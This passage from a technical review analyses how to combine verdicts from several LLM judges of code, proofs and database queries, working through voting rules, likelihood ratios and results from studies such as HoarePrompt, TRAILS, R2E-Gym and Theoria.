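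With Llama 3.1-70B, the state-annotation judge of Bouras and colleagues accepted 89.5% of correct programs and 69.2% of incorrect ones, which puts it on the wrong side of this limit. If several judges had these rates and their errors were independent within each class, a majority of three would accept 96.9% of correct programs and 77.4% of incorrect ones, so J would fall slightly, from 0.203 to 0.195. A majority of 25 would accept practically all the correct programs and 98% of the incorrect ones.

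Three such judges can still be useful if acceptance must be unanimous. They would then accept 71.7% of the correct programs and 33.1% of the incorrect ones, which gives a J of 0.39, nearly twice that of one judge.

Correlation between judges reduces how much even suitable judges can gain from being combined. Zhu roughly estimates that a large panel can gain little more than four percentage points over its typical member when every pair of judges has a correlation of 0.7 within each class. Such a panel gains only if its average false accept rate is very low or its average true accept rate is very high.

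### The best rule for each pattern of verdicts

Two judges can give four patterns of verdicts, and a rule has to decide which of them to accept. It can make each decision separately. If it accepts a pattern, it pays for the incorrect items that show it, and if it rejects the pattern, it pays for the correct ones. The cheapest rule therefore accepts a pattern when

P(pattern | correct) / P(pattern | incorrect) > L × (1 − π) / π

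The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the pattern occurs among correct items than among incorrect ones. No other rule that uses only the verdicts can have a lower expected cost. For judges 1 and 2 with independent errors, the ratios are as follows:

| Pattern | Share of correct items | Share of incorrect items | Likelihood ratio | With equal costs, accept if the share of correct items exceeds |
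|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 72% | 6% | 12 | 8% |
| Only judge 1 accepts | 18% | 24% | 0.75 | 57% |
| Only judge 2 accepts | 8% | 14% | 0.57 | 64% |
| Both reject | 2% | 56% | 0.04 | 97% |

The best rule depends on the share of items that are correct. Rejecting everything is best below 8%, unanimity from 8% to 57%, judge 1 alone from 57% to 64%, any acceptance from 64% to 97%, and accepting everything above 97%.

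With three judges, the same reasoning can favor a majority vote. Suppose each judge accepts 80% of the correct items and 20% of the incorrect ones, independently within each class. The likelihood ratio is then 64 for three acceptances, 4 for two, 1/4 for one and 1/64 for none. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a majority is best when between 20% and 80% of the items are correct. Unanimity is best below 20%, and any acceptance is best above 80%. However, ignoring the judges is better when fewer than 1.5% or more than 98.5% of the items are correct. For three of the lenient judges above, two acceptances have a ratio of only 0.57, so a majority vote fails when half the programs are correct.

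If judges have equal accept rates, accept correct items more often than incorrect ones, and make independent errors within each class, each additional acceptance raises the likelihood ratio of correct to incorrect. The best rule is then always to accept an item when at least k of the n judges accept it, for some k. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves that the ratio also rises with each acceptance when the judges' verdicts are correlated equally strongly in both classes. If the correlation is stronger in one class than in the other, the ratio may not rise with every acceptance.

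More acceptances are not always stronger evidence that an item is correct. Suppose two judges each accept 60% of the correct items, independently of each other, so both accept 36% and exactly one accepts 48%. Among the incorrect items, both accept 30% and exactly one accepts 10%. Two acceptances are then 1.2 times as likely for a correct item as for an incorrect one, while a single acceptance is 4.8 times as likely. If half the items are correct and a false acceptance is twice as bad as a false rejection, the best rule accepts an item only when the judges disagree. Few teams would trust such a rule without a large labelled sample.

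Judges that differ in accuracy should have different weights. If each judge is as accurate on correct items as on incorrect ones, and the judges' errors are independent, the likelihood ratio reduces to a weighted vote. A judge with accuracy p gets the weight log(p / (1 − p)), the log of its odds of being right. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits this result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982).

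Suppose two judges make independent errors, each is equally accurate on both classes, the classes are equally common, and both kinds of error are equally serious. The more accurate judge then always outweighs the other, and *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows that the best weighted vote is exactly as accurate as that judge. If the judges are 80% and 70% accurate, unanimity and any acceptance are both 75% accurate. A pair can beat its better judge only if at least one of the four conditions fails.

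Adding a third judge can improve accuracy, but only if the two weaker judges together outweigh the best one, meaning that their odds of being right, multiplied together, exceed the best judge's odds. If the best judge is right 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1, so two weaker judges of equal accuracy each need odds above 3 to 1, or an accuracy above 75%. If they are each right only 60% of the time, a simple majority is right 79% of the time, 11 points less than the best judge alone. In practice the weights have to be estimated from data, which introduces further errors.

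### Tests with repeated judgments by one model

The cheapest panel is one model that judges the same item several times. The two main tests of strict and lenient rules for such panels use mathematical proofs rather than code, but the judge still accepts or rejects a whole piece of work, as it would with code.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, reject a proof as soon as one check finds an error, so acceptance must be unanimous. On 300 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, adding checks steadily improved this rule's results but hardly changed those of majority voting.

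Their explanation is that a single check detects a subtle error only occasionally. If nine independent checks each have a one in four chance of detecting the error, at least one detects it 92% of the time, but a majority detects it only 5% of the time. False rejections also accumulate. If each check wrongly rejects a correct proof 2% of the time, a rule that requires all nine to accept will reject 17% of correct proofs.

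The best version of the method also splits the proof into halves and quarters and checks each part. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, it accepted 85.7% of correct proofs, compared with 92.3% for a single check. The reported scores imply that the share of incorrect proofs accepted fell from about 32% to 16%. If half the proofs were correct, accuracy would rise from 80% to 85%, but if 90% were correct, it would fall from 90% to 86%.

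How many correct proofs the method rejects depends on the model. Huang and colleagues examined samples of proofs that the method had rejected but the benchmark labelled correct. In 20 such rejections, GPT-5 had identified a critical error that the human graders missed in 9 cases and minor errors in 9, while 2 rejections were unfounded. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model, 18 of 20 were unfounded. A strict rule therefore suits a judge whose objections are usually sound, and benchmark labels can make the rule look worse than it is.

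In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) give priority to avoiding false rejections, because few candidate proofs in research mathematics are correct and human experts read whatever the judge accepts. They therefore aim to reject as many incorrect proofs as possible while rejecting no more than a fixed share of the correct ones. They tested limits of 0%, 5% and 10% with two models chosen for being relatively weak, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-5-mini. For each proof, they drew 16 judgments at random from a pool of 64 by the same model, and they averaged the results over 2,000 draws.

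The table shows the percentage of incorrect proofs that each rule rejected under the 5% limit. The rule in the last column rejects a proof when the number of rejections reaches a threshold tuned to that limit.

| Model and benchmark | One judgment | Unanimous rule | Any-accept rule | Tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Putnam100 | 0 | 0 | 19.7 | 38.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Hard2Verify | 54.4 | 1.8 | 33.3 | 69.2 |
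| gpt-oss-120b, FirstProof-Eval | 0 | 0 | 29.8 | 35.9 |
| gpt-5-mini, Putnam100 | 0 | 0 | 34.6 | 58.1 |
| gpt-5-mini, Hard2Verify | 66.3 | 82.9 | 50.9 | 82.9 |
| gpt-5-mini, FirstProof-Eval | 0 | 0 | 32.3 | 42.6 |

A zero means that the rule rejected more than 5% of the correct proofs, so Nie and colleagues replaced it with accepting every proof. The original rule may still have found errors. The unanimous rule exceeded even the 10% limit on Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval with both models. With 16 independent judgments, each would have to reject fewer than about 0.3% of correct proofs to keep the unanimous rule's rejections below 5%. The unanimous rule met all three limits only with gpt-5-mini on Hard2Verify, where it rejected 82.9% of the incorrect proofs, compared with 66.3% for one judgment.

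The any-accept rule stayed within the 5% limit on every benchmark, but where a stricter rule also meets the limit, any-accept lets through more incorrect proofs than necessary. On Hard2Verify, it rejected fewer incorrect proofs than a single judgment did.

The two studies are consistent. The unanimous rule finds more errors but also produces more false rejections. That increase was acceptable under Huang and colleagues' measure, which weights both classes equally, but usually not under a 5% limit.

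The tuned threshold did at least as well as both fixed rules in every row, but Nie and colleagues tuned it on the same proofs they used to score it. The datasets also contain few correct proofs: 50 in Putnam100, 37 in Hard2Verify and 35 in FirstProof-Eval. In the last two, a 5% limit on false rejections allows only one, so a single unusual proof can change which thresholds qualify.

When the threshold for gpt-oss-120b was instead set on 100 other correct Putnam proofs, with a safety margin for chance, even requiring 16 rejections out of 16 was not strict enough for the 5% limit. The 10% limit required 15 rejections out of 16. With that threshold, the rule rejected 1 of the 50 correct test proofs and 17 of the 58 incorrect ones (29%). It had rejected 45.5% of the incorrect proofs when the threshold was set on the test proofs themselves.

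More judgments did not help much either. With gpt-oss-120b and the 5% limit, when the number of judgments increased from 16 to 64, the share of incorrect proofs rejected went from 41.4% to 39.7% on Putnam100 and stayed at 35.6% on FirstProof-Eval. More judgments give a better estimate of how often the model rejects a given proof, but they cannot separate a correct proof from an incorrect one that the model rejects equally often.

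Checking the objections did help. In Nie and colleagues' method, the model first lists possible errors in the whole proof and in its parts, then judges each error 16 times. The method rejects the proof if, for any one error, enough of the 16 judgments confirm that the error is real and invalidates the proof. With the threshold set from the other Putnam proofs and the 5% limit, it rejected 45 of the 58 incorrect proofs and 2 of the 50 correct ones.

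## Combining different ways of checking the same work

When one model judges the same proof 16 times, combining the votes reduces its chance errors but doesn't remove an error it makes every time. A different checking method might avoid that error. For example, running tests on a program can expose a bug that a judge missed when reading the code, though the judge may still need to read the code to find bugs that no test triggers.

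Bouras and colleagues used four open models from 2024 to run five checking methods on their 645 contest solutions. They didn't combine the methods, but their published accept rates imply limits on how well some combinations could have performed.

### Reading a program and testing it

The state-annotation method HoarePrompt is named after Hoare logic, a 1969 system for proving programs correct. A Hoare triple consists of a condition that holds before a piece of code, the code itself, and a condition that holds afterwards. HoarePrompt puts both conditions in plain English, and the condition after one statement becomes the condition before the next. For an if statement, the model describes the two branches separately and then merges the descriptions.

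Loops are harder, because the description has to cover any number of iterations. For example, one program computed the smallest difference between the first element of a list and any other element. When Qwen2.5-72B summarised the loop in a single step, it wrongly wrote that the program found the smallest difference between neighbouring elements. It described the program correctly after working through three iterations, but not after one. In a pilot test on 140 other programs with Llama 3.1-70B, MCC was 0.211 without worked iterations, 0.262 with three and 0.231 with five.

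The fifth method in the comparison is state annotation without the worked iterations, which costs about a tenth as much. With Qwen2.5-72B, the five methods had these accept rates:

| Checking method | True accept rate | False accept rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.2% | 22.6% | 0.156 |
| Written reasoning | 71.4% | 52.7% | 0.187 |
| Generated tests | 5.2% | 0.7% | 0.045 |
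| State annotation | 66.7% | 40.9% | 0.258 |
| State annotation, no worked iterations | 61.8% | 38.7% | 0.231 |

Across the four models, the test judge accepted between 5% and 11% of the correct programs. Bouras and colleagues examined its false rejections by hand. In 58% of them, the model had interpreted the problem correctly but worked out the wrong output. In another 19% it had misinterpreted what the program should do, and in 21% the test accepted only one of several valid answers.

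The test judge in effect applies a unanimous rule, since it accepts a program only if the program passes every test the judge wrote. Qwen2.5-72B wrote about 17 tests per program. If 84% of its expected outputs were right and its errors were independent from test to test, only 5% of correct programs would pass all 17.

The following limits on combining the test judge with the written-reasoning judge are calculated from the published rates, not measured by Bouras and colleagues. If both judges must accept a program, at most 5.2% of the correct programs get through, so J cannot exceed 0.052. The any-accept rule does best if every correct program the test judge accepts is one the reasoning judge rejected, and every incorrect program it accepts is one the reasoning judge also accepted. The true accept rate is then 71.4% + 5.2% = 76.6% and the false accept rate stays at 52.7%, so J is 0.239, below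 the 0.258 that state annotation reaches alone.

State annotation and tests could do slightly better together. With the any-accept rule, their combined J would be between 0.251 and 0.310, depending on how their acceptances overlap, and 0.271 if their errors were independent within each class. In the best case, the combination would accept about 17 more of the 323 correct programs, raising accuracy from 62.9% to 65.5%. The test judge accepts correct programs at about seven times the rate of incorrect ones, so its acceptance is good evidence of correctness, but it accepts too few programs to help much.

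The published rates for state annotation and written reasoning barely constrain how accurate the two methods would be in combination. If their errors were independent within each class, requiring both to accept would give a true accept rate of 47.6%, a false accept rate of 21.6% and a J of 0.261, which is practically the same J as state annotation alone. J would be lower if the two methods tended to falsely accept the same items, and higher if they tended to falsely reject the same items.

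These limits apply to old models, and stronger models write better tests. Bouras and colleagues also gave the judges' objections as feedback to a model that was writing programs for 100 contest problems. Llama 3.1-70B solved 30% of the problems without feedback and 29% with feedback from generated tests. GPT-4.1, a stronger model, solved 37% without feedback and 42% with it. Both models did better with feedback from state annotation than with feedback from tests. Llama solved 33% and GPT-4.1 solved 47%.

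### Checking an output instead of predicting it

TRAILS, the method in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026), changes the test judge so that the model no longer has to work out the right output and a single mistaken test no longer leads to rejection.

The model reads the specification and lists three scenarios that the program should handle, then writes inputs for each. TRAILS runs the program on these inputs. If an input crashes the program, the model tries to repair the input, and TRAILS drops it if the repairs fail. TRAILS also drops inputs that run the same lines of code as another input, and keeps at most three per scenario. The model then judges whether each output is right, given the specification and the input but not the program. TRAILS accepts the program if the model approves a large enough share of the outputs. A threshold of 80% worked best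 overall.

Hiding the program keeps a judge from accepting a wrong answer because the code produces it. In a coin game between Alice and Bob, an incorrect program named Bob as the winner on an input where Alice, who moves first, should win. A written-reasoning judge traced the code, also got "Bob" and accepted the program. When the model saw only the rules of the game, the input and the answer "Bob", it identified the contradiction between the answer and the rules.

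Hiding the program from the judge can also cause it to miss bugs. One incorrect program called itself endlessly whenever x was greater than y. TRAILS assumes that a crash may be the input's fault, so it threw out every input that would have exposed the bug and judged the program on the cases that worked. A judge that reads the code has a better chance of finding such a bug.

Tambon and Papadakis compared TRAILS against written reasoning and against HoarePrompt without worked iterations, using three open models. They sampled contest solutions from the collection of Bouras and colleagues, taking one correct and one incorrect solution per problem where possible. TRAILS had the highest MCC with every model. With Qwen3-Coder it had 0.246, compared with 0.186 for written reasoning and 0.223 for HoarePrompt. The corresponding figures were 0.261, 0.212 and 0.223 with Devstral-Small, and 0.431, 0.332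 and 0.269 with Olmo 3.1. The threshold was set on the same programs, which favours TRAILS somewhat. TRAILS also used roughly 30,000 tokens per program, about twice as many as HoarePrompt and over ten times as many as written reasoning.

They ran each method three times and counted how many programs each method or set of methods judged correctly in all three runs. They published these counts separately for correct and incorrect programs, and the counts can be used to estimate how a combination would perform. The table adds the counts for correct and incorrect programs together and includes a second dataset, LiveCodeBench, for which a small model wrote the programs.

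| Dataset and model | All three methods right | At least two right | Best single method | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest solutions, Qwen3-Coder | 48 | 136 | 148 | 243 |
| Contest solutions, Devstral-Small | 45 | 129 | 135 | 228 |
| Contest solutions, Olmo 3.1 | 68 | 156 | 177 | 258 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder | 73 | 110 | 110 | 138 |
| LiveCodeBench, Devstral-Small | 41 | 88 | 91 | 128 |
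| LiveCodeBench, Olmo 3.1 | 55 | 96 | 103 | 130 |

The last two columns differ widely, so the methods err on different programs. But a majority vote is certain to be right in every run only on the programs in the "at least two" column, and that count is never higher than the best single method's. The vote might do somewhat better, because different pairs of methods can be right in different runs. The counts therefore provide no evidence that voting beats the best single method, but they don't prove that it does worse.

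One reason is that two of the three methods read the code and can outvote TRAILS, which doesn't. With Olmo 3.1, TRAILS accepted 100 correct contest solutions in every run. For 57 of these, neither of the other two methods was right every time. A majority vote is certain to accept only 46 correct solutions, although it is certain to reject 110 incorrect ones, compared with 77 for TRAILS alone.

The totals also favor methods that reject many programs. With Qwen3-Coder, written reasoning has the best total on the contest solutions, but that total is made up of 115 incorrect programs and only 33 correct ones. Rejecting every program would do about as well, since there are roughly 150 incorrect programs and the verdict would never change between runs. With Devstral-Small, the unanimous rule has a total of at least 146, against 135 for the best single method, but only 22 of those 146 programs are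 correct.

Tambon and Papadakis suggest combining the methods but did not test a combination. Their counts indicate that a simple vote would be a poor choice. A better rule would have to give TRAILS more weight for some patterns of verdicts than for others.

### Averaging scores from different prompts

A panel can also average scores instead of counting verdicts. Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*, do this with GPT-4o mini, a small older model, in a system later renamed SE-Jury. The model scores each piece of work from 0 to 100 with five strategies:

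- It scores the work directly against the requirement.
- It rechecks the reasons it gave for the direct score and adjusts the score if they were wrong.
- It judges whether the work is equivalent to a correct reference solution.
- It writes tests and then estimates, without running anything, whether the work would pass them.
- It lists the properties that make the reference solution correct and looks for them in the work.

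Most of these strategies rely on a correct solution, which the judges in the previous two studies didn't have.

The direct strategy comes in two versions, with and without the reference solution, so there are six prompts and 57 possible teams of two or more. For each dataset, Zhou and colleagues take ten labelled items, average each team's scores for each item, and keep the team whose averages correlate best with the labels.

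They measure success by the mean of three correlation coefficients between the system's scores and human ratings. The selected team scored higher than the average of all strategies on three of four datasets:

| Dataset | Selected team | All strategies | One plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNaLa (short Python programs) | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Card2Code (Python code for game cards) | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
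| APR-Assess (bug fixes) | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Summary-Assess (descriptions of code) | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

For the descriptions of code, averaging the scores from all the strategies was no better than simply asking for a score, so adding methods evidently doesn't always help, even when each has a sensible rationale.

The improvement over earlier metrics also depends on which correlation coefficient is used. On CoNaLa, the selected team ranked the programs only slightly better than ICE-Score, an existing metric whose prompt closely resembles the direct strategy. Their Kendall rank correlations with the ratings were 0.603 and 0.593. The team's advantage was much larger on Pearson's coefficient, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. The team had 0.712 and ICE-Score had 0.304.

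Zhou and colleagues give no scores for the individual strategies, so it is unclear whether any team beat its best member. Selecting a team on only ten items is also noisy. If two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.6 on ten items, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.05 to 0.89. The best of 57 teams on ten items therefore leads partly by luck, although selection clearly helped on the bug fixes.

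### Choosing the best of several fixes

The largest gain from combining two checking methods on code comes from a task in which the methods select one of several attempted fixes. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, trained a coding agent to fix software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues. The agent solved 34.4% of the issues in a single attempt. With 26 attempts per issue, it produced at least one correct fix for 64.4% of them, which is the highest score that any method of picking one of the 26 could reach.

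Jain and colleagues built two judges to pick among the fixes. The test-based judge is an agent that explores the software, writes new tests for the issue and scores each fix by how many of these tests it passes. A fix scores zero if it does worse on the project's existing tests than the best of the other fixes. The reading judge is a model trained on successful and failed attempts. It reads the issue, the fix and the full record of the agent's work, then estimates the probability that the attempt succeeded. As the number of attempts grew, the share of issues solved levelled off at 43.7% with the test-based judge and 42.8% with the reading judge.

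The combination works in two steps. It first keeps only the n fixes with the highest reading scores. Then it adds the two scores:

combined score = number of tests passed + reading score

The reading score is a probability between zero and one, so in the second step it can't outweigh an extra passed test and only breaks ties between fixes that pass the same number. Suppose fixes A, B and C pass 6, 6 and 7 tests and have reading scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.05. The test-based judge alone would pick C. If n is two, the combination discards C in the first step and picks A over B in the second.

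This rule solved 51.0% of the issues, 7.3 percentage points more than the better judge alone, closing about a third of the gap between that judge and the ceiling. It solved 49.8% without the first step and 47.4% with only the project's existing tests.

The two judges have complementary weaknesses. The judge that runs generated tests left many fixes tied, because for most issues fewer than a fifth of the tests separated the best correct fixes from the best incorrect ones. A few tests passed incorrect fixes and failed correct ones. The reading judge rarely produces ties, but it relies heavily on the agent's commentary. When Jain and colleagues trained it on the fixes alone, its result fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. In one failed attempt that it wrongly approved, it gave most weight to passages where the agent said the fix worked.

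Ties matter when a system has to choose one fix, because it must pick among the tied fixes at random or by some other rule. They matter much less when it accepts or rejects each fix separately, so part of the gain probably wouldn't carry over to that case.

OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that the benchmark was no longer useful, because some of its problems had appeared in training data and many of the tests that OpenAI audited failed correct solutions (Epoch AI, "SWE-bench Verified", September 2026). The 51% is best used to compare three ways of choosing from the same 26 attempts, because such flaws affect that comparison less than they affect a comparison between agents.

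A simpler way to select an answer is to count approvals. Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, gave judges different instructions, such as to check the mathematics, the logic or the units, and picked the candidate with the most approvals. They tested this on 100 programming problems from HumanEval, with eight models each writing 16 candidates per problem. Counting approvals beat choosing the most common answer for six of the eight models. Compared with using a trained scoring model, it did better for three models, equally well for three and worse for two. Neither comparison was with the best single judge on the panel, so these results don't show how much was gained by combining the judges' votes.

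One of their examples shows a problem with counting such votes equally. Three of five judges found an error in a solution to a math problem. One of the two that approved it had instructions to check unit conversions, but the problem had no units. A judge with a narrow task will approve nearly everything outside that task, so its approval is weak evidence that a solution is correct, even though its rejection may be strong evidence of an error. Requiring unanimous approval suits such judges better than a majority vote, provided that their objections are usually sound.

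### One judge that reads and runs tests

A single judge can also both read and test a program. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a problem, a program and a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code). The model can identify a possible bug while reading and then write a test for it. If it rejects the program, it must usually supply an input on which the program fails.

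They tested this on 900 programs for problems from the 2026 USACO contests, a third of them correct. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B only read the programs, 65.1% of its verdicts were right, slightly below the 66.7% it would get by rejecting every program. With the sandbox, its accuracy rose to 71.4%. Nearly all of that gain came from the easier problems, where accuracy rose from 66.4% to 85.6%. On the harder problems, it rose from 64.6% to 65.3%.

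The model evidently had to learn how to use the tests. Deng and colleagues trained it further, giving it most of the reward for rejecting an incorrect program only if it supplied an input that made the program fail. Accuracy then reached 87.4% overall and 84.5% on the harder problems. When they rewarded only correct verdicts in a trial run, the model nearly stopped running tests, and its accuracy on the validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

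A stronger model can do about as well by reading alone, without any tests. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 86.1% this way. It is therefore worth finding out whether a stronger judge would cost less before adding a second checking method to a weak one.

### Three ways of checking exam answers

The most complete published comparison of rules for combining different checking methods concerns exam answers, not code. Saldivar and Slivinski used 185 expert-level problems, mostly in mathematics, from a cleaned version of Humanity's Last Exam. A model with web search got 155 right and 30 wrong. Saldivar and Slivinski then used three methods to decide which answers to accept.

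The first method, Theoria, rewrites the answer as a series of small steps. Each step lists what has been established so far and gives one justification for what changes: a citation, a computation or a fact stated in the problem. Separate judges check whether the justification in each step covers the whole change. An unstated assumption should then show up as a change without a justification. If a check fails, Theoria can attempt a limited number of repairs before it declines the answer. It accepted 105 answers.

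The other two methods are holistic judges, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 (labelled Codex in the study). Each reads the whole answer and gives it a confidence score. To match Theoria's coverage, Saldivar and Slivinski accepted the 105 answers that each judge scored highest.

| Rule | Accepted | Right | Wrong | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoria | 105 | 96 | 9 | 91.4% | 56.8% |
| Opus | 105 | 97 | 8 | 92.4% | 56.8% |
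| Codex | 105 | 98 | 7 | 93.3% | 56.8% |
| Theoria and Opus both accept | 77 | 74 | 3 | 96.1% | 41.6% |
| Theoria and Codex both accept | 86 | 82 | 4 | 95.3% | 46.5% |
| All three accept | 67 | 65 | 2 | 97.0% | 36.2% |
| Majority | 109 | 102 | 7 | 93.6% | 58.9% |
| Any accepts | 140 | 125 | 15 | 89.3% | 75.7% |

The majority rule has higher precision and coverage than Codex, the best single method, only because it accepts four more correct answers. Both accept seven wrong ones. With a lower threshold, Codex could also accept four more answers. Of the 80 answers it rejected, 57 (71%) were right. If the four extra answers were right at that rate, Codex would accept about 101 right answers and 8 wrong ones, compared with 102 and 7 for the majority rule. Codex might do better than that, since the extra answers would be the highest-scored of the 80.

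The any-accept rule, which uses three methods, does worse than a single judge with a different prompt. In another test, Saldivar and Slivinski told Opus to accept an answer only if it was highly confident, and otherwise to abstain. Opus accepted 134 right answers and 14 wrong ones. The any-accept rule accepted fewer right answers and 15 wrong ones.

Requiring all the judges to agree lowers the number of wrong answers accepted from seven to two, but it also rejects 90 of the 155 right ones. A single judge can also be made stricter, so the fair comparison would be with the 67 answers that Codex scored highest, since unanimity also accepts 67.

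### How different the three methods' errors were

Saldivar and Slivinski attribute the gains to how little the errors overlap. In their overlap table, Theoria and Opus share two wrongly accepted answers, and Codex shares four with each of them. They compare the Jaccard indices with the value that identical errors would give, not with the value expected by chance. Each method accepted seven to nine of the 30 wrong answers, so each pair would share about two by chance. Theoria and Opus therefore overlap about as much as they would if their errors were independent. For each of the other two pairs, an overlap as large as the one observed would happen by chance roughly 6% of the time. There is no sign that any pair's errors overlap less than chance predicts.

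The paper also claims that two paired methods never fail on the same problem. Its table contradicts this, since every pair shares errors and all three methods failed on the same two problems. The claim rests on an oracle that picks the best 105 answers from those that at least one of the two methods accepted. The oracle reaches 100% precision for every pair only because the two methods together accepted at least 105 right answers, which lets it leave out the shared errors. Theoria and Opus, for example, together accepted 119 right answers.

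Letting through one or two fewer errors is weak evidence that one combination rule is better than another, because some of the counts are uncertain and the labels are open to doubt. The overlap table lists eight errors for Theoria, while the table of combination rules implies nine. Counting the ninth raises the number of errors Theoria shares with Opus from two to three. Only six of the overlap table's eight problems appear in a separate list of the nine disputed answers. When four models reviewed those nine disputes to check the labels, they consistently sided with the answer key on one and with Theoria on two, and reached no consistent verdict on the other six.

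Another experiment used GPT-5.5 for both kinds of checking, so only the method differed. Saldivar and Slivinski planted one error in each of 95 proofs from 15 fields. Theoria's step-by-step judges caught 90 of the errors, and a holistic judge caught 79. Most of the difference came from hidden assumptions. The step-by-step judges caught 29 of these 32 errors, and the holistic judge caught 20. The two methods did equally well on arithmetic errors and misapplied theorems.

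The step-by-step judges caught 12 errors that the holistic judge missed, and the holistic judge caught one that they missed. Rejecting a proof whenever either method flags an error would therefore catch 91 of the 95 errors, one more than step-by-step checking alone.

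## Panels of different models and the errors they share

Two ways to get different errors from a panel are to change the checking method and to give the same prompt to different models. Using different models takes less work because there is no new method to design, but it helps only if the models make different mistakes. Models from competing developers may have learned from much the same text, and so may make the same mistakes.

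### Unanimous committees for database queries

Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested panels of models on SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They prepared 82 plain-language requests for an online shop's database, ranging from simple lookups to nested queries. Fifteen open models translated each request into a query, which counted as correct if it returned the same results as a human-written query on ten test databases.

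The six models that wrote the best queries then served as judges. Each judge received the request, the database structure and a query, and accepted or rejected the query. Every judge assessed all 492 queries the six had written, including its own. Ullah and Serwadda scored all 63 possible committees of one to six judges under the unanimous rule.

The best single judges, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, each had a J just below 0.4. Some of the others accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the incorrect ones. The best pairs and triples had a slightly higher J but still accepted up to about 60% of the incorrect queries. Committees of four or five accepted far fewer incorrect queries but also rejected more of the correct ones.

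The small gain for pairs and triples is weak evidence that committees help. Ullah and Serwadda compared the best of 15 pairs and the best of 20 triples with the best of only six single judges, all on the same queries, so the committees had more chances to score well by luck. A slightly higher J may also mean lower accuracy here, because J ignores the share of queries that are correct. Most of the 492 queries were correct, since five of the six models had solved almost all the tasks.

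How well a model wrote queries was a poor predictor of how well it judged them. Codegemma:7b solved almost all the tasks but was the weakest single judge, with a J near or below zero for nearly every model whose queries it assessed. The triple with the highest J still included codegemma, alongside the two gpt-oss models. When a committee accepts a query only if every member does, a judge that accepts almost everything rarely changes the verdict, so this triple probably behaved much like the two gpt-oss models alone.

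The judges' performance also varied with the model that wrote the query. As a single judge, gpt-oss-120b had a J above 0.8 on queries written by codellama:34b, about twice its overall J. When codellama judged its own queries, its J was about zero. A team that uses one model to write its queries should therefore test judges on that model's output.

Ullah and Serwadda required the judges to be unanimous because a wrong query can corrupt an analysis without anyone noticing, while a rejected query goes to a human reviewer. They did not test majority voting, so it is unknown whether a majority of these six judges would outperform the best of them.

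### A second reviewer from another developer

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared getting a second review from the same model with getting one from a different model. The task was to list defects, so the results don't carry over directly to accept-or-reject verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each, such as wrong facts, contradictions and missing functions. In the main comparison, the reviewers were Claude Opus 4.6, in a new session, and GPT-5.4. Both saw only the finished work.

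One review by each model found these errors:

| | GPT-5.4 found it | GPT-5.4 missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude found it | 35 | 21 | 56 |
| Claude missed it | 29 | 65 | 94 |
| Total | 64 | 86 | 150 |

The two reviews together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). The difference is 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 22).

The two models still found more of the same errors than chance predicts (phi = 0.31). If they had found errors independently, they would have had about 24 in common and found 96 different errors between them. Some planted errors were evidently easier than others for both models to find.

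The mixed pair also had a stronger second reviewer, which may explain much of its lead. Claude's three reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so a second Claude review would have been weaker than GPT-5.4's, which found 64, even if all the errors it found were new. Comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews is a fairer test of whether using different models helps in itself. Song could make this comparison for 29 of the 30 pieces of work, which contained 145 errors. The mixed pair found 82 and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference of 4 percentage points (confidence interval −2 to 10) that could be due to chance.

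Song's method of counting matches may also have favored GPT-5.4. A program matched each reported issue to the planted errors, partly by comparing keywords with descriptions in Korean. In the first run, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, while most of the other reviews were in Korean, so the program may have missed some of Claude's correct findings.

Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only from 85 errors to 87. Each additional reviewer also adds false alarms. On average, only 31.5% of the issues Claude reported and 27.5% of those GPT-5.4 reported matched a planted error, though some of the rest may have been real defects.

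Which model gave the second review mattered at least as much as whether it came from another developer. Song scored single reviews by F1, which combines precision and recall. With the same prompt, Claude in a new session scored 28.6%, GPT-5.4 32.1% and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash 27.0%. On code alone, Claude scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 29.8%, but on the tutorials Claude scored 24.5% and GPT-5.4 40.7%. Adding GPT-5.4 may therefore help less on code than it does overall. Asking Claude to look again in the same conversation lowered its score to 21.7%.

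Song also examined accept-or-reject verdicts, using published data on 900 responses by two older models, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, of which 649 contained errors. A pair of judges rejected a response if either judge did. Pairs that included a judge from another developer caught 0.5 percentage points more of the responses with errors than pairs in which the model that wrote the response judged it twice with different prompts (confidence interval −1.2 to 2.2). Where the mixed pair caught more errors, it also rejected more correct responses, as a merely stricter judge would.

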